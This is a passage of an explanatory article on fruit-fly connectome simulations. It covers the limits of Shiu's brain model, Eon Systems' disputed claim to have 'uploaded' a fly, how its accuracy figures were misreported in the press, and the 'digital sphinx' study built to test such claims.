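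*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), a conference abstract covering more than 90 cell types, adds direction and color preference to the list of successes. But adding up the activity of a cell's inputs, each weighted by its connections, described the cell's response poorly. The strongest inputs resembled one another more than chance would predict and had more influence than their share of the synapses would suggest. The integrate-and-fire neurons in Shiu's model also add up their inputs by synapse count, although the firing threshold may give strong inputs some extra influence there too.

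Currier also found that cell types that respond alike tend to have similar wiring, but similar wiring does not guarantee similar responses. Simulations have to predict responses from wiring, which is the less reliable direction. In The Transmitter, Clandinin compared the simulations to a pointillist painting, which gives a good picture from a distance but dissolves up close. "Some of the papers have tried to stare at every dot," he said.

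This is close to Shiu's own position, since his group claims only a coarse description. The Stanford results also come from vision, where many neurons don't spike, and may not carry over to taste or touch. Still, naming the individual neurons necessary for feeding is more specific than a coarse description, and the model got some of them wrong.

### One fly at one moment

The FlyWire map shows the connections in one fly's brain at one moment. In living flies, connections change with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Adriane Otopalik, a group leader at Janelia who trained in Marder's laboratory, told The Transmitter that plasticity "is what makes a brain a brain" and that it seems odd to design a model that ignores it.

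The model can't learn, for example, that an odor predicts sugar, because the strengths of its synapses never change. In the fly's main memory center, according to Scheffer and Meinertzhagen, learning seems to change the strength of existing synapses without adding or removing any. If so, two flies with different memories could have the same synapse counts, and a model that gives every synapse the same strength would be identical for both. Synapses and neurons also change without learning. In part of the visual system, the number of synapses rises and falls over the day, and certain neurons switch between spiking and smooth signaling on a daily cycle.

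Leaving out synaptic plasticity is probably the least damaging omission for the behaviors that Shiu's group tested, because proboscis extension and grooming are reflexes and each simulation lasts one second. Modelers can add plasticity later, as Asis did to simulate odor learning in a modified version of the model, but they have to get the rule for changing synapses from other experiments.

Differences between individual flies are a harder objection to dismiss. Genetically identical flies can have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A map of one fly's brain can't show which features are typical of flies and which are particular to that fly. Minnick and colleagues' results on a second female's map are encouraging for the main feeding pathways, but several of their other pathways failed. It isn't clear how much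 of that is due to real differences between flies and how much to differences in how the two maps were made.

### Fitting the missing values

Srinivas Turaga and Jakob Macke, a machine learning researcher at the University of Tübingen, take a position between the two camps. They accept that wiring doesn't determine function. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024), which they co-wrote, cites mathematical results showing that many different networks can perform the same task. But they argue that if you also know what a circuit is for, you can work out some of the properties that the map leaves out.

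Their model covers about 45,000 neurons of the visual system. They fixed the connections and their signs but treated the other values as unknown: a time constant and resting voltage for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each connection between two types. They then showed the network film clips and adjusted these values until a decoder could read the direction and speed of motion from its activity.

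They trained 50 models this way without fitting them to any recordings from flies, so fitting does not explain the close match with the 26 earlier studies. For example, the models correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's motion detectors. Wiring mattered a great deal here too, since the results got much worse when the group changed the connections or their signs.

Training a model on a task partly solves the problem of identical neurons, but only where researchers can say what the circuit does. Shiu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is serious for a whole brain, which has no single task. Good performance also doesn't guarantee that every detail is right. Some other neurons in the trained models also seemed to detect motion, and Macke told The Transmitter that whether they do so in real flies is still an empirical question. Lappalainen (2024) acknowledges in *How a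 tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI* that the models also lack neuromodulation and electrical synapses.

Another way to determine the missing values is to record from some of the neurons. An abstract for a theory talk, posted on the seminar site World Wide, describes a test of this with pairs of artificial networks. Each pair had a "teacher" network, representing the real brain, and a "student" network with the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The researchers trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the shared connections were often not enough to determine the activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity. The result is hopeful for connectomics, although a real fly's map has gaps, and the recordings usually come from animals other than the one mapped.

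Shiu and his co-authors recommend something similar in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Shiu's model has enough neurons to pass their 90% threshold for a "whole brain", but it would rank lowest on their scale for both plasticity and neuromodulation. They say nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation needs. To find out, they want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, which is very rarely done now.

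Pospisil and colleagues have proposed measuring the fly's "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. Testing every pair among 140,000 neurons would be impractical. But only about 0.01% of pairs have a synapse between them, and if the other pairs have little direct effect on each other, the connectome cuts the number of measurements by a factor of about 10,000. Neuropeptides and gap junctions could undermine that assumption, because they let neurons influence each other without a chemical synapse.

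## The missing body and the claim of an uploaded fly

The model's paper and the FlyWire map appeared in the same issue of *Nature*, and the map got most of the attention. The US National Institutes of Health, which supported the mapping, announced it in *Researchers fully map neural connections of the fruit fly brain* (2024). HealthDay's *So Fly* (2024) and the BBC also covered the map. When the discussion site Slashdot relayed the BBC's story as *Fly Brain Breakthrough 'Huge Leap' To Unlock Human Mind*, a reader commented that the obvious next step was to run the connectome in a virtual fly and see how it behaved.

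Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, tried this in March 2026. Its cofounder Alexander Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly crossing a sandpit toward slices of banana, stopping to clean itself, and then eating. Beside the fly, a cloud of dots in the shape of its brain lit up and faded. Wissner-Gross called this the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviors in a body.

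On March 8, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), made a stronger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, describing the virtual fly as "a real uploaded animal." He also acknowledged that Eon couldn't trace the neurons that move the body, because nobody had scanned the body of the fly whose brain was mapped, and that the virtual fly couldn't form long-term memories.

The posts reached millions of people, and Elon Musk replied "wow." Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) called the results very preliminary but worth celebrating. Robert Hart was much more critical in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), pointing out that the only evidence at first was two short videos.

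### The accuracy figures in the press

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly has "91% behavior accuracy." Wissner-Gross gave a figure of 95% for the 2024 model in a post that Human Progress reprinted. Both numbers almost certainly come from the 2024 paper, which reports 91% for all the tested predictions and 95% for the screen of cell types. Neither measures how well the virtual fly behaves, since the 2024 model had no body.

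The meaning of the numbers changed as outlets repeated them. In Futurism, Tangermann's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* said that the model had predicted the simulated fly's motor behavior with 95% accuracy. In Gizmodo, Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* said that Eon claimed the virtual neurons' firing matches a real fly's with 95% accuracy. That would be a far more impressive result, but Shiu's group never tested it. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a December investor newsletter, still applied the 91% to a simulated body that walks and grooms.

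Hart, who studied animal behavior for a master's degree, wrote that he couldn't work out what the 91% meant. Alexander Bates, a fly neuroscientist at Harvard Medical School who co-wrote the 2024 paper on the model, told Hart that Eon's later technical post didn't explain it either.

### How Eon's fly works

Eon published that technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), two days after Andregg's announcement. The team had combined three existing models: the 2024 brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model of the visual system, and a virtual fly body called NeuroMechFly. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL built NeuroMechFly from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The body has 87 joints and runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates forces and contact between objects.

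Eon's system repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates 15 ms of activity in response.
3. The software reads a few chosen neurons and converts their activity into simple commands.
4. Ready-made controllers carry out the commands by moving the body for 15 ms. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

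The commands in the video depend on very few cells:

| Neurons read | Command to the body |
|---|---|
| oDN1 | Walk forward at a certain speed |
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turn |
| Antennal descending neurons, such as aDN1 | Groom the antennae |
| MN9 | Feed |

A real fly's brain sends commands through more than 1,000 descending neurons to the ventral nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn them into leg movements. Eon's fly has no nerve cord, so the walking controller, rather than the brain model, coordinates the six legs and sets the joint angles. The controller's developers had already trained it to imitate real flies. Eon compares its approach to driving a car, where the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake predict much of the car's motion without a simulation of the engine.

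Eon's simulated fly greatly simplifies how a living fly controls its walking. Sapkal and colleagues found that silencing the neuron oDN1 doesn't slow a living fly down, but in Eon's fly oDN1 controls forward speed, so silencing it would presumably stop the fly.

Eon also had to decide how strongly dust should activate the touch neurons, and how far the body should turn when DNa01 fires at a given rate. Nobody has measured most of these relationships, and Eon says it chose them by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. The 15 ms time step makes it harder to convert firing rates into movement, because a neuron firing at 100 Hz produces only one or two spikes per step. Eon adds that updating every 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviors.

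The virtual fly's visual model sends its activity to the brain model, but Eon Systems calls this activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it does not yet substantially affect behavior. Neurons in the brain model that detect an approaching object activate the descending neurons for escape, but Eon has not connected those descending neurons to the body. The fly therefore finds its food by invisible taste cues, although a viewer could easily assume that it sees the banana.

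Eon's post is much more cautious than the announcement. Eon acknowledges that the simulated fly has few senses and behaviors, uses simplified neurons, and lacks learning and internal states such as hunger. It also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. It expects a wider range of behavior to require more measurements from real flies and probably some learning.

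### What the video can show

The most damaging objection is that the video would look much the same without a connectome. In Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston points out that someone could replace the brain model with three rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The body's controllers would still produce the same lifelike movements. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a video of their virtual fly navigating an environment in a similar way without a connectome.

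Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a ready-made body can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the brain model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the walking controller can still turn it into a normal step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also suspects that the virtual environment is so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. If so, the fly never has to choose between, say, grooming and eating, and the video can't show whether its brain model handles such choices correctly.

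Srinivas Turaga, who co-wrote the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if someone connected it to NeuroMechFly in this way. His claim may be too strong if Eon's description is accurate. With a hand-set connection, the body feeds only when MN9 fires, and sugar almost never made MN9 fire in the 2024 shuffle test. A random network would probably make the body walk convincingly whenever it activated oDN1, but it would rarely make the body feed in response to sugar. In Minnick and colleagues' rewiring test, the body found far fewer odor sources, which also suggests that the wiring can matter when the link to the body is fixed.

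The three-rule script is a harder problem for Eon because the script would also do the right thing at the right time. Telling the brain model from the script requires evidence beyond the fly's outward behavior, such as which neurons are necessary for feeding. The 2024 model predicted this fairly well, which the script can't do. The 2024 experiments are still the best evidence for the brain model, and Eon has published no test showing that the virtual fly adds to that evidence.

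Outsiders also have difficulty checking what Eon did. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released code for the brain model, most of which was already public in some form, but not for the link between brain and body. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, told Hart that a claim like this needs a technical report detailed enough for other scientists to reproduce the work.

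### What counts as an upload

Uploading an animal would mean making a digital copy that is, in some sense, the same animal. Zeleznikow-Johnston compares this to uploading a photo, where the file on the computer is the photo itself rather than a sketch of it. He would expect an uploaded fly to do everything the original could and to respond to new situations as the original would have. A neuroscientist should also be able to study its brain in place of the real one.

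Eon's fly isn't a copy of any one fly. Its brain wiring comes from one female, its body from a scan of another fly, and its visual activity from the trained visual model. The Carboncopies Foundation considers an upload a generic model unless it has the memories of a particular individual and its internal compass and other brain activity match those of a living fly.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who has long advocated preserving brains so that people might one day upload them, called the video misleading in a statement on X. He argued that researchers still lack a catalog of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that completing one will probably take many years, possibly decades. He accused Eon of claiming credit for that future achievement to raise money. Hayworth does believe that uploading a fly is possible.

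A less accurate criticism came from Aran Nayebi, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Hart that the simulation lacks details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. The brain model does include crude versions of both, in its predicted transmitters and synapse counts, although Nayebi is right that these are only estimates.

Shiu partly agreed with the critics. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, he said the virtual fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model." "Embodied model" fits better, because a digital twin usually represents one particular object and Eon's fly combines data from several animals. Shiu added that the company partly wanted to convey that the work was exciting and no longer science fiction.

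Andregg stood by his claim when Hart twice asked him about it. He said he thinks uploading has different levels and isn't all or nothing. He also said he and his collaborators think the fly is conscious in a limited sense. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that inferring experience from a simulation of a conscious system is "a category error."

Andregg has a point about degrees, at least for emulations, which the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also grades by how much of the biology they include. But Zeleznikow-Johnston replies that if a model with realistic wiring counts as a partial upload, then the 2024 model was already one before Eon gave it a body, as were the Lappalainen model and any other simulation that uses real wiring. On that definition, the March announcement reported nothing new about the brain. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics,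 told Hart that nobody should speak of an "uploaded animal," because emulating a brain leaves out the rest of the animal.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington responded with *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), which describes a virtual fly body that walks like a fly using the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. Bing Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill are not opposed to simulating connectomes, and both worked on the study that found a possible circuit for the fly's walking rhythm. They had started the sphinx project in December 2025, but Brunton hurried to finish it when Eon's video came out. Eon had approached them both in early 2025 about collaborating, but they did not end up working together.

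The group simulated the worm's neurons with smooth changes in activity instead of spikes, because most of the worm's neurons don't spike. They set the strength and sign of each connection much as Shiu's group had. The virtual fly body had 148 sensors measuring the angles of its legs and body and how they were changing. The group connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring what each neuron does in a worm.

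An artificial neural network called a decoder linked the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs. It received the activity of the motor neurons and controlled 42 actuators, which turn the joints of the six legs. The decoder was trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts itself to get a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies. Training did not change the worm's connections.

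The sphinx walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. Brunton and colleagues call the model biologically meaningless, since a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. They conclude that realistic behavior is not evidence of a realistic brain when a trained network connects the brain to the body. In their view, a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder.

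But they didn't test this, which was one of the main complaints when the journal *eLife* reviewed the paper. The first reviewer of *The digital sphinx* agreed that the group was right to challenge Eon, but asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had similarly told The Transmitter that researchers who combine deep learning with connectomes should check whether a random connectome produces the same behavior. *eLife* published the paper with its reviews on August 17, 2026, and the group has not yet released a revised version.

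The control matters because the worm's wiring might have helped. A worm crawls by bending rhythmically, and the second reviewer suggested that the decoder could be using circuits that produce this rhythm. The paper instead attributes the rhythmic activity in the simulated neurons to the stepping legs, which kept sending rhythmic signals back to them. Testing a random network that receives the same signals would help settle the question. The third reviewer doubted that the worm's connectome could produce less rhythmic behavior, such as navigating by sight. That reviewer also asked how the group would have recognized a meaningless model if they hadn't built one on purpose, for example if they had used a fly's brain and connected its senses correctly. The paper gives no test for this, but it recommends that modelers make predictions and check them in real animals.

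*eLife*'s editors judged the evidence for the main claim to be solid. The claim doesn't depend on the missing control, because a model with a worm's brain still walked like a fly, even if the worm's rhythm helped.

How directly this applies to Eon depends on how the company connected its fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the pieces and trained the networks to imitate a walking fly. Eon Systems says that it set the mappings by hand and used controllers that had learned by imitation. Both accounts could be partly right, because reinforcement learning is one way to train a controller to imitate an animal, as the sphinx shows. Without the code, outsiders can't settle the matter. The table follows Eon's own account:

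| | 2024 model | Eon's fly | Digital sphinx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Fly brain | Fly brain | Worm nervous system |
| Output | Firing of named neurons | Movement of a fly body | Movement of a fly body |
| Link from neurons to movement | None | Hand-set commands to ready-made controllers | Trained decoder |
| Source of the realistic walking | No walking | Controllers trained to imitate flies | Decoder trained to imitate flies |

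In both virtual flies, the realistic walking comes from training on real flies, so it is little evidence about the brain model. The sphinx's decoder learned to use whatever activity the worm's neurons produced. Eon says its controllers instead respond to particular neurons that biologists had already linked to particular behaviors. The brain model's wiring can therefore still affect when the fly grooms or feeds, but not how its legs move.

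The sphinx has little bearing on the 2024 model, which has no decoder that could make up for wrong wiring. Shiu's group also tested the model's predictions in living flies, as Brunton and colleagues recommend. The sphinx is a more serious warning for anyone who adds a body to the model and then trains the connection between the two.

### A map with a nerve cord

A more complete wiring map could make some of these substitutes unnecessary. On September 3, 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date, and *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) reports that it has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. An earlier map, from a female, also included the cord, and Minnick and colleagues had already simulated it.

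With the nerve cord included, a simulated command can travel from the brain to the leg motor neurons, and modelers can try to produce walking without a ready-made controller. But the male map has about 750 synapses per neuron, nearly twice as many as FlyWire, so W_syn in Shiu's model would probably need retuning here too, if the two projects count synapses comparably. Modelers also need to know which muscle each motor neuron controls and what each sensory neuron detects. Brunton's group says that biologists have only partly worked this out, and that the virtual bodies still lack realistic muscles.

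Within days of the map's release, programmers were posting videos of fly connectomes playing Doom and Super Mario 64. Others showed them playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, working in Minecraft or controlling a robot. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The programmer behind the Beat Saber fly said it had overtrained on a single track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw.

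Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or used training to change the connectome's connection strengths. In both cases, Mineault writes, "the connectome is beside the point." He is glad the public is enjoying the science and thinks some of the experiments may lead to real research. But he says nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop is still a research problem.
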